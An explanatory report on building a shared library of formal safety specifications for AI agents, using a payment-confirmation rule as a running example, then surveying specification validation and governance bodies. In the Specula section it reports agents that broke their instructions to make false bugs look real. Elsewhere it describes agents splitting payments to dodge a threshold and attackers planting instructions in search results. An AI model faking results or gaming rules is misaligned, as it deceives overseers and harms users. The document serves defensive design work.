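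This works only if all entries use the same event definitions. Suppose the fraud team had written charge(p, a) where the first entry has pay(p, a). The compiler would treat these as unrelated events and report no conflict. Both developers would then map the same tool call to both events, and their agents would stop making large payments for no apparent reason. Conversely, if "confirm" means a tap on a screen in one entry and a signature on a monthly budget in the other, the compiler will report a conflict that does not exist. The maintainers therefore need to agree on a list of events and their meanings before they accept many rules.

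### Combining scores

Logical rules are easier to combine than scores, because a system either satisfies both rules or it doesn't, but much of the evidence about AI systems comes as scores. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a calculus for combining them. Its basic unit is a "formal safety assertion", a record with six parts: the property's identifier, a description, the metric, the value, the evidence and the context in which the value holds. The evidence includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset or model, so nobody can quietly attach an old score to a new version.

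The calculus has three operations. Propagation works out what happens to an assertion when a developer changes a component. For example, once a model has trained on a dataset, the assertion "this dataset contains no personal information" has to be replaced by one about how well the model resists leaking its training data. Aggregation combines assertions about several components. Dependency makes one assertion valid only if others are, so a chatbot's "truthful" label could require both accurate documents and a reliable search through them. Dependency would be useful to a library, because a claim to conform to the payment rule could depend on a successful test of the event mapping and would lapse whenever the developer changed the mapping.

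Aggregation is the weakest of the three because the calculus leaves the developer to choose the function. Zhao suggests that if two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, a conservative choice is to give the pair the lower score, 0.6. But the pair can do worse than either model. Suppose the scores are the shares of attacked inputs that each model classifies correctly, so the first model fails on 20% of them and the second on 40%. If these are different inputs and every tie is resolved in favor of the wrong answer, the pair fails on 60% and should score 0.4. Two developers could also choose different functions and report different scores for identical systems, so a shared library would have to specify the function and the assumptions that justify it.

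Zhao's evaluation is one worked example, a chatbot that looks up documents before answering. Its 8,000 original documents have an accuracy score of 0.95, and a developer adds 2,000 with a score of 0.80. The weighted average is

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

This score is fair for the collection, but not necessarily for the answers. If half of the users' questions draw on the new documents, the documents used in answers have an average score of only 0.875. Later in the example, the factual error rate in live answers rises from 2% to 5%. The system alerts the engineers because the rate exceeds the 3% limit, and returns to its previous version because the rate also exceeds 4%.

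Zhao presents the example as a proof of concept, and it shows how the parts fit together. Zhao argues that a full check would take seconds even in a large project but gives no measured times, and does not test whether the combined scores predict how real systems behave.

### When a rule gets stricter

Suppose version 2 of the payment rule shortens the limit from 60 seconds to 30. A's payment at 10:00:40 satisfied version 1 but would violate version 2. Any record that satisfies version 2 also satisfies version 1, because a confirmation from the last 30 seconds is also one from the last 60. A's earlier claim to conform to version 1 is still true, but A can no longer advertise that it "conforms to the payment rule" without giving the version number, because customers would reasonably take that to mean the current version.

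A program can sometimes work out how two versions are related. AWS offers one for Cedar policies that can report, for example, that the new set is more permissive than the old. Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so the program could compare the two payment rules only if the developer's software calculated the age of the confirmation and supplied it with each request.

If A has kept its events, it can also run version 2 on last month's record and count the payments that came between 30 and 60 seconds after confirmation. A high count would mean that many users are slow to finish a booking. But A could not tell from the replay what the agent would have done after the monitor blocked a payment. The agent might have asked the user again or given up on the trip. Kekatos and colleagues note the same limitation in their own replays.

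A change in definitions causes more trouble than a change in a number. Suppose version 3 adds an event, hold(p, a), for money that a hotel reserves on a card, and requires a confirmation for it too. B's old mapping never produces hold events. If B installs the new rule but forgets to update the mapping, the monitor will report no violations even when the agent allows holds without confirmation.

Existing formats handle version changes differently. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations*, existing software by default keeps producing records in the older version it already used. This keeps engineers' charts from breaking, but it would be risky for a safety monitor. AP2 puts a version number in the name of each mandate type and requires programs to match the name exactly, so an outdated record causes an error instead of passing unnoticed. A safety library should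 probably follow AP2, and a claim of conformance should give the versions of both the specification and the event mapping.

### Principles and an architecture

Kumar and Jha set out six principles for this kind of infrastructure:

- Elicitability: people who know the subject, such as a payments manager, can write a specification without first becoming experts in formal methods.
- Composability: specifications from independent teams combine without contradicting or silently overriding one another.
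- Conformity: "payment" means the same in every system.
- Adversary-awareness: every specification includes a threat model. In the travel example, an attacker can plant instructions in search results.
- Traceability: every decision to allow or block an action leads back to the specification behind it.
- Governability: each specification has an owner, a review process and a procedure for retiring it.

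They borrow all six from older fields and don't claim to have invented any. The first partly conflicts with the need for precision. `confirm_within(60s)` is easy for a payments manager to write, but it can be read in two ways. A good authoring tool would have to detect both readings and prompt the manager to choose the intended one.

Their reference architecture shows how the principles could work together. An expert writes a specification, and a compiler checks it for conflicts and for clauses that can never apply. The compiler then produces policies and monitors for a "sidecar", a separate program that every tool call must pass through. When A's agent tries to pay at 10:01:10, the sidecar first checks whether the agent may make payments at all. It then looks for a recent confirmation, finds none and blocks the call. If the payment had passed both checks, the sidecar would also have checked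 whether it would put the user's total spending over budget. The sidecar logs the decision with the version of the specification, the clause and the person or group responsible for it. If the user complains, A can look up the exact text that caused the block, and the owner can revise it.

The architecture has no separate component for event mapping. That is understandable when one organisation designs its agent and specifications together, but A and B would each have to add such a component between the agent and the sidecar.

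Kumar and Jha's prototype, CARMA, had no measured results at publication. They listed its specification language, decision log and version-controlled store of specifications as implemented, though nobody had independently validated them. The two parts that A and B would need most were conflict detection between specifications, which was still in progress, and shared definitions, which worked only within one field, data warehousing.

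## How can reviewers tell whether a shared specification is right?

The payment rule that A and B adopted, based on an example by Kumar and Jha, has a flaw that would cost users money. It requires a matching confirmation from the last 60 seconds for any payment above $100, but it doesn't limit how many payments one confirmation can cover. If the user confirms $300 for Hotel Aurora at 10:00:00 and the agent pays at 10:00:40, the agent can pay another $300 at 10:00:50, because the monitor finds a recent confirmation both times. This can happen without an attacker. If the hotel's server is slow to reply, the agent may assume the first payment failed and try again.

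To repair the rule, the library can give every confirmation its own number, c, and require each payment to quote the number it relies on:

always, for every c, p and a: if pay(c, p, a) occurs and a > 100, then confirm(c, p, a) occurred in the last 60 seconds, and no earlier payment quoted c

or, in symbols,

G ∀c ∀p ∀a ((pay(c, p, a) ∧ a > 100) → (◆[0,60] confirm(c, p, a) ∧ ¬used(c)))

where used(c) is true if an earlier payment quoted c. The monitor now blocks the payment at 10:00:50, because the payment at 10:00:40 has already quoted the only confirmation.

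Suppose A had proved, before anyone noticed the flaw, that its payment gateway never violates the first formula. The proof would be correct but useless to a user who paid $600 for a $300 room. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) begins from failures of this kind. It reports that in January 2022 Notional Finance found a double-spending vulnerability in a smart contract, a program that handles money on a blockchain. The contract was already in use and had a formal proof, but part of its specification was vacuous, so the proof would succeed even for a faulty program. Manual inspection had missed this.

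*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) points out that no algorithm can guarantee that a specification matches what its authors wanted, because people express their intentions in ordinary language. Reviewers can only look for mismatches, where the specification permits something its authors meant to forbid (too weak) or forbids something they meant to permit (too strong).

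### Test records

The easiest method is to write short records of events and decide in advance which records the rule should accept. The table applies this method to the first formula, the repaired one, and a simpler repair that someone might well propose, which forbids a second payment of the same amount to the same payee within 60 seconds. All the events concern a $300 payment to Hotel Aurora.

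| Record | Right verdict | First formula | No repeat within 60 seconds | One payment per confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm at 10:00:00, pay at 10:00:40 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Confirm at 10:00:00, pay at 10:00:40 and 10:00:50 | Reject | Accept (wrong) | Reject | Reject |
| Confirm at 10:00:00 and 10:00:20 for two rooms, pay at 10:00:10 and 10:00:30 | Accept | Accept | Reject (wrong) | Accept |
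| Confirm at 10:00:00, pay at 10:01:10 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The simpler repair stops the double payment but also stops a family from booking two rooms. Reviewers would miss this second effect if they tested the repair only on records that it should reject.

The better repair also has a gap. If the agent sends two payments with the same number at the same instant, neither is earlier, so both pass. So the specification must also require the monitor to handle payments one at a time.

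Test records cover only the cases that somebody thought of, but a program can generate more at random. According to Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, random testing flagged about 10% of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak. Experts wrote many of those, so a library's first drafts will probably have a similar problem.

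### Rules that pass too easily

A rule of the form "if X happens, then Y" holds on any record where X never happens. Suppose A's agent spends six months booking $80 bus tickets. Its log contains no violations of the payment rule, but it contains no payments above $100 either, so it provides no evidence about how A handles them. A vacuity check finds this by replacing the second half of the rule with something impossible:

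always, for every p and a: if pay(p, a) occurs and a > 100, then false

If the log satisfies even this version, the condition never occurred. The same check detects an event mapping that produces no pay events because someone renamed a tool. A library could require every conformance claim to include the number of times the condition occurred.

Reviewers can also use mutation, in which a program makes a small change to the specification, such as replacing 60 seconds with 30, and checks whether the existing proof still works. Suppose A's gateway always pays within five seconds of the confirmation. The proof then works for the 30-second rule too, which shows that the original rule permits something A's gateway never does, namely paying 30 to 60 seconds after the confirmation. A person has to decide whether the authors meant to permit this. Here they probably did, since some booking sites are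 slow. Changes that loosen the rule, such as replacing 60 with 90, are uninformative because the proof is certain to still work.

Mutation would not have found the double payment, because changing one number or comparison in the first formula doesn't add the missing requirement that each confirmation count only once.

### Second drafts and expert readers

A library could ask two people to translate the same prose rule into a formula without seeing each other's work. A solver would then look for a record that satisfies one formula and violates the other. If one person wrote the first payment formula and the other wrote the simpler repair, the solver could return the record with payments at 10:00:40 and 10:00:50. The two people would have to discuss what the rule is for, and might notice that neither formula is right.

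This works only where the drafts differ. If the prose doesn't mention currency, both authors may leave it out, and the solver will find no disagreement over a case where a user confirms 300 yen and pays 300 dollars. The drafts may also differ because their authors disagree about what a specification is. *Not All Specifications Are Created Equal* (2024), an experience report from a smart-contract project, found three common views of this among experienced developers new to formal verification. It warns that such differences can fragment the guarantees a project gets.

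Some questions have to come from a person who knows the subject. A payments manager would probably ask what happens when the user's bank declines the first attempt. Under the repaired rule, that attempt has already quoted c, so the user must confirm again before the agent can retry. The authors may want this, or they may have meant "pay" to cover only payments that go through. A solver would not detect the ambiguity, because both readings are consistent.

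### IronSpec

Goldweber and colleagues combined several of these methods in IronSpec, a three-part tool for Dafny. Dafny is the verification language also used to check plans in the airline work.

The sanity checker compares a specification with the inputs and outputs of the program it describes. It raises its most serious warning if the specification never refers to the input or leaves the output unrestricted, and a milder one if the specification restricts only part of the output. If the payment records have a currency field, a checker like this could warn that the payment rule ignores currency.

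The second part is a method for writing small proofs about particular cases, which serve as test records. A tester might try to prove that a specification for sorting rejects the output [42, 500] for the input [42, 1, 500]. If the attempt fails, the tester tries to prove that the specification accepts this output. If this second proof succeeds, the specification has an error.

The third part generates mutations automatically and filters them. It first discards mutations that leave the specification equivalent or weaker, then those that make it vacuous, and finally those that break the full proof. The tester sees only the strongest of the remaining mutations.

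The evaluation covered 14 specifications. Eight were small examples, most with planted errors, and six came from real open-source systems with formal proofs. Goldweber and colleagues found ten errors in the real systems, at least one in each, and the systems' developers confirmed all ten. The researchers got their first hint of five errors from the sanity checker, of three from the hand-written proofs, and of two from mutation.

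Two of the errors were in an AWS encryption library. Its specification would have accepted an encryption program that returned a single zero byte for every message. The actual program appeared to be correct, but a faulty update could have passed the same proof. AWS used this version as a reference for building the library in other programming languages.

The errors in QBFT, a protocol from the Ethereum ecosystem, are a better warning for AI safety because they concerned the threat model. QBFT is meant to keep a group of computers in agreement even if some are malicious. Its specification wrongly prevented a malicious computer from copying signatures out of certain messages. It also wrongly allowed such a computer to use signatures it had never received, and it defined a function for creating new blocks too loosely. These errors cancelled out, so the proof worked. When Goldweber and colleagues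 removed the first restriction, the proof failed, and they constructed a run in which the protocol broke its safety property. A threat model for the payment rule could go wrong similarly if it let attackers plant instructions in search results but overlooked hotel reviews.

The methods take a moderate amount of work. Goldweber and colleagues were not experts in these systems, yet they found one error in a file server within an hour or two. A full set of small proofs for the largest systems took up to several days. Mutation testing ran for about three hours on a cluster of 21 servers for the largest system. It also produces false alarms: of 61 surviving mutations, 13 pointed to behaviour that the specification writers had intended to permit. All 13 were among the 25 mutations that survived in the real systems, so more than half of the warnings there were false. Goldweber and colleagues report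 that they could dismiss these quickly.

IronSpec found errors in all six real systems, which is strong evidence that a proof and an expert author are not enough to make a specification right. It is weaker evidence that a specification is safe to adopt after passing IronSpec's checks, because nobody knows how many errors IronSpec missed.

### When AI writes the specification

An LLM can now draft a formal specification very cheaply, and in a favourable setting the drafts are good. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) gave two models 110 small Dafny programs with descriptions and tests, and let the models revise their work after each error report. The models' specifications were logically equivalent to an expert's for 106 of the 110 programs (96.4%).

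The other four had followed the code too closely or ignored a restriction in the description. In one similar case, the description asked for any position at which a value occurs in a list. The code searched from the left and returned the first such position, and a model's specification required that one. A correct program that returned the last position would have failed the specification. Faria and colleagues caught these errors with tests that a correct specification should fail, and the model then corrected all four.

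The results are much worse when the code is faulty and the models aren't told. The test in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included 903 faulty C programs, and three models were given each program's code and requirement. A faithful specification should make verification fail on these programs, but each model produced one for only about a quarter of them.

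Across the three models, specifications let the faulty program pass 185 times. In 74 cases the specification was too weak to expose the error, and in 111 the model had apparently copied the program's wrong behaviour into the specification.

One of their correct programs shows why copying the code into a specification is tempting. The program counts the cells in a diamond that starts as one cell and gains a layer at each step. For a diamond of order n, it returns 2n(n − 1) + 1 (13 for n = 3). When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a specification requiring the result to equal 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the verifier proved this immediately. When it also saw the description, it defined the diamond layer by layer, which is closer to the requirement, but the verifier could not complete the proof. If the formula had been wrong, copying it would have led to an equally quick proof of the wrong result.

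Several differences help explain the gap between the two studies. Wang and colleagues used harder programs and a less convenient language, turned off the models' reasoning mode, and allowed only one attempt in the main test. They also classified each specification by running up to 40 tests on it. This method agreed only moderately with human judgement and left many of GPT-5.5's more complex specifications unclassified, so the true share of faithful specifications may be higher than a quarter. Letting the models revise their work raised the combined share only from 25.0% to 29.5%, and it slightly lowered GPT-5.5's result compared with the same procedure without revision.

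*Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that specifications generated by earlier models caught one in eight real errors in a collection of large Java projects, which is useful but far from complete coverage. *Spec-Harness* (2026) proposes measuring how much of a program's intended behaviour a specification captures, scoring its assumptions about inputs separately from its requirements on results. This measure is a better target for a library than the share of drafts that pass a verifier.

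Contributors to a library should draft shared rules from the requirement, not from any one developer's code. If A asked a model to derive the payment rule from A's own gateway code, and that code allowed double payments, the draft might allow them too. Hiding the code makes program verification harder, because the models then lack details they need for the proof. The missing details matter less for the payment rule, which describes only events.

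### Specula's bugs and mistakes

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) automates every step for software in which many processes or computers run at once. Coding agents read a system's code, documents and error reports, then write down properties that should always hold and build a mathematical model of the system. A program replays recorded runs of the real software to check that the model permits them, and a model checker searches the model for violations. An agent then tries to reproduce each violation in the real software.

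The Specula team applied it to 48 open-source systems, including MongoDB, and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The team reported 89 to the systems' developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24 by the time of writing. A run cost $19 to $168, with a median of $57, and took 1.4 to 9.9 hours. In the team's earlier projects, experts took months to write such specifications.

The agents made many mistakes. Specula had to correct its models of all 48 systems and its lists of properties for 36 of them. In one case, an agent changed a model to match a recorded run, but the change let a delayed message delete data that the system had already committed, which the real software would not allow. Comparing the model with recorded runs could not expose this error, but the model checker found it because the changed model violated a separate property.

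In another case, an agent assumed that a link's two gateways could never both be on standby. It needed four counterexamples to correct this assumption, because both gateways could legitimately be on standby in several situations. An engineer who knew the equipment might have listed those situations at the start.

With the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the reproduction stage. For six of them, the agent violated its instructions by putting the running software into an illegal state so that the bug seemed real. Cheng and colleagues saw no such violations with Claude Opus 4.8. They caution that the process does not formally guarantee that a model of the software is accurate or that its list of properties is complete.

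Specula's success at finding bugs also doesn't transfer directly to writing safety rules. Specula's agents cited code and comments as a source for 87% of the properties. When they found that MongoDB could report data as saved before writing it to permanent storage, they traced this to a deliberate choice by its developers and adopted a weaker property. That makes sense for finding bugs in MongoDB, but the maintainers of a safety library shouldn't relax the payment rule just because one developer's agent has a deliberate exception to it.

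Besides errors in AI-written formalisations, Barrett and colleagues worry about AI-written proofs that are valid but that people can't understand, so they limit AI tools to an advisory role in CSLib. For a safety library, an incomprehensible specification is a bigger problem than an incomprehensible proof, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but reviewers have to understand a specification to tell whether it is worth having.

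Drafts that are easy to produce also give reviewers more to check, and Mathlib is already short of reviewers. AI may help more if maintainers use it to look for errors in specifications, by generating unusual test records, writing second drafts and explaining surviving mutations. A false alarm would waste some of a reviewer's time, but that is less harmful than a mistaken rule, which could reach every developer that adopts it.

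### More reviewers, and more people affected

Publishing a specification lets outsiders find its errors, as Goldweber and colleagues did. It would also let B's engineers catch a mistake that A's engineers had stopped noticing. But if everyone misses a mistake, every adopter's specification will contain it.

Sharing a specification can make the average user safer while making a simultaneous failure more likely. Suppose five developers each write their own payment rule, and each rule has an independent 20% chance of a serious flaw. On average, one developer has a flawed rule, and the chance that all five do is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose they share one rule, and the extra review cuts the chance of a flaw to 5%. The average number of developers with a flawed rule falls to 0.25, but the chance that all five have one rises to 1 in 20. These numbers are invented, and separate teams often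 make similar mistakes, which would narrow the difference in the chance that all five rules are flawed.

Developers can limit the damage by keeping a second safeguard that doesn't come from the library. For example, B could cap each user's total daily spending. The cap wouldn't stop one double payment for a hotel room, but it would stop an agent from repeating the mistake a hundred times. A bank's fraud checks can also limit the damage, as long as the bank hasn't copied them from the library.

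Agents and developers can also satisfy the wording of a shared rule without serving its purpose. An agent that learns by trial and error to avoid blocked payments may learn to split a $300 booking into three payments of $100, which even the repaired rule allows without a confirmation. A developer could split payments deliberately to spare its customers the confirmation, and still claim conformance. Maintainers could close this gap by applying the threshold to the total an agent pays one seller in a day, but somebody may then find another.

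Reviewers could keep some test records private so that developers can't tune their systems to the published ones. They could also measure the harm the rule is meant to prevent. If complaints about unauthorised charges keep rising while every agent follows the rule, it is probably missing something.

### Does publication help attackers?

Anyone who reads the payment rule learns that payments of $100 or less need no confirmation, so an attacker who plants instructions in search results would ask for $99. Keeping the threshold secret would help only briefly, because the attacker could open an account with A and find it through test purchases, halving the range of possible values each time. If the threshold is a whole number of dollars up to $1,000, this takes about ten purchases.

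Cryptographers have dealt with the same worry for much longer. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains its design, as long as the key stays secret. Designs leak, and replacing one is far harder than replacing a key. Publishing a design also lets critics look for flaws in it. Before the US government chose the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2000, it published the candidate designs and invited cryptographers around the world to break them.

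The argument applies well to exact rules about an agent's actions. The repaired payment rule still works when attackers know the formula, because knowing it doesn't let them produce a confirmation the user never gave. If a rule works only while attackers haven't read it, reviewers should treat that as a defect.

Open review works less well for rules that depend on a classifier. With a copy of the classifier, an attacker could try millions of phrasings in private until one got past it. If the classifier is secret, the attacker has to test phrasings on the live system, where the developer can notice and limit the attempts. A library could publish such a rule and its measured error rates while restricting access to the classifier. For a rule about DNA synthesis machines, the library might also need to restrict access to the list of forbidden sequences, since an attacker could use it to learn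 which ones are dangerous.

Newly discovered flaws also need to be kept secret for a while. If a reviewer announced the double-payment flaw the day it was found, attackers would learn of a weakness in every adopter's agent. The reviewer should be able to report it privately and give A and B a fixed period to respond before the library publishes the correction. A and B could install the new formula quickly, but they would need longer to add confirmation numbers to their logs and event mappings.

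## Who would run the library, and who would decide?

Suppose a reviewer privately reports the double-payment flaw to the library. Developer A prefers the quick repair, which blocks a second payment of the same amount to the same payee within 60 seconds, because A can install it without changing its logs. Developer B prefers numbered confirmations because its customers often book two rooms at once. Test records can show how the repairs differ, but someone needs the authority to choose between them.

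### Eight decisions

The founders of a library would have to settle eight questions, preferably before the first dispute:

- Who may propose an entry or a change? If only members can, an outside researcher who finds a flaw needs a member to put it forward.
- Who accepts it? Mathlib leaves the final decision to a maintainer, but a committee could vote instead.
- How do disputes end? A and B could appeal to a panel, or each could publish its own version, which would leave the library with two payment rules.
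- Who can issue an urgent correction? A few people need this power, and it could come with a limit, such as the correction expiring after 90 days unless the usual process confirms it.
- When do maintainers withdraw an entry? They might do so when nobody looks after it or a better rule replaces it. The old text should stay available, because past claims of conformance refer to it.
- Which licence and patent terms apply? If a company holds a patent on numbered confirmations, it could help write the rule and then charge everyone who follows it.
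- Who pays? Careful review takes time, and a library also needs lawyers and computing.
- Who certifies conformance? The developer could do it, or an auditor that the developer pays, or the library's own staff.

The number of votes needed to change a rule can matter as much as who votes. If four members of a nine-person committee work for AI developers and any change needs six votes, those four can block every stricter rule. If a change needs only five votes, the other five members can tighten a rule without them, but the four need only one ally to loosen it. The library could therefore require five votes to tighten a rule and six to loosen it.

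Formal specifications make such a system easier to run, because a program can often prove which of two versions is stricter. But the stricter rule is not always better. A's quick repair blocks every double payment that B's would, but it also blocks legitimate bookings of two rooms. If the committee adopted A's repair in a hurry, replacing it with B's would count as loosening and need the sixth vote.

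### Volunteer maintainers

Volunteers do much of the work on Mathlib, and a safety library could start the same way. Anyone could propose a change, and one maintainer could accept a correction the same day. An ordinary open-source licence would cover the text. But nobody could require a volunteer to deal with a payment flaw over a weekend, and Mathlib's backlog of about 1,500 proposed changes shows how slow routine review can get.

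Volunteers can be quite independent, since no developer pays them for the role. But many of the people who understand AI agents best work for AI developers, and outsiders can't see those companies' logs. A company could gain influence without doing anything improper, by paying its employees to review changes that nobody else has time for. After a few years, its employees might be the only people who know the library well enough to become maintainers.

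Volunteers would struggle most with certification. They could publish test purchases for an event mapping, but they would have no staff to inspect a developer's systems and no money to defend a refusal in court.

### An industry foundation

A foundation can own the library's name and repository, collect membership fees and employ staff. Collecting fees no longer looks like the main obstacle. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after MCP and other agent formats, passed 300 members in less than a year, and its paying Gold Members now include Ant Group and the Royal Bank of Canada (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

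Existing foundations also have procedures for proposals and licences. In an email to members of an Eclipse Foundation working group, Juan Rico describes a Red Hat employee's proposal for a subgroup on AI policy. Interested members sign up, and if the steering committee then approves the subgroup, it can start meeting. At the World Wide Web Consortium, participants in a group on agent protocols contribute under a standard agreement (W3C, 2025). That agreement covers patents as well as copyright, so a safety library wouldn't have to invent its own terms.

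Certification is possible too. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, governs a specification called Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) and keeps a registry of conforming products. According to Airia (2026), which sells one of them, a conforming product must intercept every action an agent attempts, check it against policy, and then allow, deny, modify or defer it, or "step up". It must also produce a signed receipt that auditors can verify. Airia says fewer than ten platforms conform.

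AARM covers how a product enforces policies but leaves the policies to the customer. A product could fully conform to AARM and still enforce the payment rule that allows double payments. A shared library could supply better policies for such products, and AARM's registry is a reasonable model for recording who conforms to which version.

A foundation's weakness is that its members fund and choose the work. Small developers may lack the staff to attend every working group, and users of AI systems usually have no vote. A foundation can reserve seats for outsiders, but they need time and often money to participate.

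### A self-regulatory body

A self-regulatory body can both publish rules and penalise members that break them. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms. Its staff write rules, inspect firms and bring disciplinary cases, and it can fine or expel a firm.

FINRA's power depends on the law. Most US brokerage firms that deal with the public must join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reviews its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. An AI body without similar legal backing could expel a developer, but the developer could keep selling its models. Expulsion would be an effective penalty only if customers, insurers or governments made membership valuable.

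A body whose members build the models would have excellent access to expertise, and with only a few members it could act fast. But capture would be more likely, because the body might have to punish the companies that pay for it and supply its experts. Critics add that such bodies protect incumbents.

### A formal standards organisation

At ISO and IEC, national standards bodies vote on draft international standards. IEEE can organise votes by company, as it did for the driving standard. All three organisations already have rules for proposals, appeals and withdrawal, and governments and buyers recognise their standards.

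Standards bodies, however, are too slow to deal with a flaw that costs users money. IEEE took 28 months to get from announcing its driving project to publication, though it had expected to need about a year. Europe's standards for its AI Act go through a working draft, a public enquiry, meetings to resolve comments and a final validation. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, but adds that the dates are still subject to regular updates.

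The slow process gives more people a say. During the European enquiry, people in any participating country can comment on a draft even if they don't belong to their country's national standards organisation. Also, once the EU recognises a finished standard for the AI Act, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

Capture takes a different form here, because companies that can afford to send people to meetings for years have more influence than those that can only send comments. These organisations also often accept a promise to license a patent on "reasonable" terms, which may include a royalty, and many of their standards cost money to read. Both would be a nuisance for a library meant to let anyone run its monitors and look for mistakes.

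### A government institute

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already test frontier models. OpenAI reports in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that its testing partnerships with them led to concrete improvements in its systems. OpenAI is describing its own testers, but its account suggests that developers will give government experts access they might refuse a rival.

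An institute doesn't need developers' fees, so it could be the most independent option. It could also hold material that a public library shouldn't publish, such as private test records or the list of dangerous DNA sequences. But it would depend on politicians, who can cut its budget or change its priorities after an election.

A library for competing developers would also have to work across borders, and governments don't all want the same rules. In November 2026, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, backed independent assessments and better incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement contained no timetable or sanctions, and that Japan's prime minister stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Under those conditions, an institute could maintain a common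 rule about payments, but foreign developers may not let it make the final decision on every entry.

| Arrangement | Speed | Independence from developers | Access to expertise | Likely route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer maintainers | Fast for small fixes, unreliable for the rest | Fairly high at first | Good on formal methods, poor on private systems | A company supplies most of the reviewers |
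| Industry foundation | Moderate | Moderate to low | Good | Paying members choose the work |
| Self-regulatory body | Potentially fast | Low without outside oversight | Very good | Members fund and staff their own regulator |
| Formal standards organisation | Slow | Moderate | Good, if experts can spare the time | Large companies outlast everyone else in meetings |
| Government institute | Varies with budget and politics | High | Good where developers cooperate | Ministers, or reliance on developers for access |

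No single arrangement handles all eight decisions well, but a library could divide them among different bodies. A foundation could own the text and pay maintainers, who could issue urgent corrections. A government institute could keep the private test records, and a formal standards organisation could adopt entries that had been stable for several years. The body that writes the rules should not also sell certificates, because that income would give it a reason to write rules that many customers can meet.

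### The Appia Foundation

The closest existing organisation to such a foundation is Appia, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched on 17 June. The Joint Development Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation, provides its corporate and legal structure, as it does for other groups writing specifications. Of the 13 initial members, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supply models and platforms, and Arm designs chips. Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron, Mitsubishi Electric, Ericsson and Mastercard use AI in their own industries. The other three are Nemko and Naaia, which help assess AI systems, and the insurer Armilla AI. The initial members included Google and OpenAI, which are direct rivals in frontier AI, but not Anthropic or Meta.

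Appia wants to turn existing standards, such as those of ISO and IEC, into criteria that an assessor can apply. It divides its specifications into two layers:

- Requirements and Guidance covers what a system or organisation has to do.
- Assessment Enablement covers how someone evaluates whether it does.

For a travel agent, the Requirements and Guidance layer might call for the user's approval before large payments, while the Assessment Enablement layer might list the purchases an assessor should try. (This is an illustration, not an Appia specification.)

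The specifications are modular, so each company provides evidence only for its own part of a system. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company develops the language model, a second adapts it to assess candidates, a contractor connects it to the personnel software, and the employer configures it. Under Appia's plan, the other three would receive evidence from the model's developer, so they wouldn't have to repeat its tests.

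That could save a lot of work, but only if the evidence comes with its assumptions. Suppose a provider proves that its gateway blocks unconfirmed payments, and a contractor then gives the agent a second payment tool that bypasses the gateway. The proof is still correct, but it no longer covers all of the agent's payments. With a formal specification, the provider could state "every payment passes through this gateway" as a condition for the next company to check.

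Appia has so far settled the easier of the eight decisions. According to the Appia Foundation's FAQ, members write the specifications in working groups open to all members. Membership has steering, general and contributor tiers. General members help shape the whole programme, while contributing members work on particular parts. Anyone may use the specifications for free, although some refer to standards that other bodies publish on their own terms. The Steering Committee will decide whether Appia develops certification schemes. Conforming to the specifications does not in itself mean that a company complies with the law. The FAQ gives no procedure for urgent corrections, withdrawals or disputes between members.

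Clubic points out that the founders are writing rules they will have to follow. Nemko Digital, part of a founding member that assesses and certifies AI systems, presents early membership as a chance to shape the criteria. It makes sense to consult assessors because they know which criteria they can apply, but they also earn more if the criteria require more assessment. Appia plans an advisory board with members from academia, government and civil society. The board could point out these conflicts of interest, but it would need votes or a right to publish its objections to do much about them.

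The specifications are still being drafted, according to the FAQ, though Appia has published a white paper and Clubic reports that work on the EU's AI Act began at the launch. Membership has grown since June. OPAQUE (2026), which sells technology for processing confidential data, joined in July and wants to contribute its work on enforcing policies while agents run.

Nothing Appia has announced is machine-checkable. The launch announcement promises testing criteria, evaluation guidelines and categories of components, and neither it nor the FAQ mentions a formal language. TRACE, a related project that OPAQUE developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute, comes closer. It is a format for signed records of what an AI system ran, which policies applied and which tools it used. A program can verify the signature, which relies on a secure part of the computer's hardware. In August,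 the Linux Foundation's TRACE announcement (2026) placed the technical work with the Coalition for Secure AI, which is separate from Appia.

TRACE could supply evidence for a specification library. If A's record listed version 1 of the payment rule, an auditor could confirm that A's monitor had that version installed. The record would not show that version 1 allows double payments, so the library would still need its own reviewers.

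### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be a self-regulatory body. The idea dates from July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. He modelled it on FINRA and expected industry to provide most of the money, because it would need strong technical staff and a lot of computing power. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

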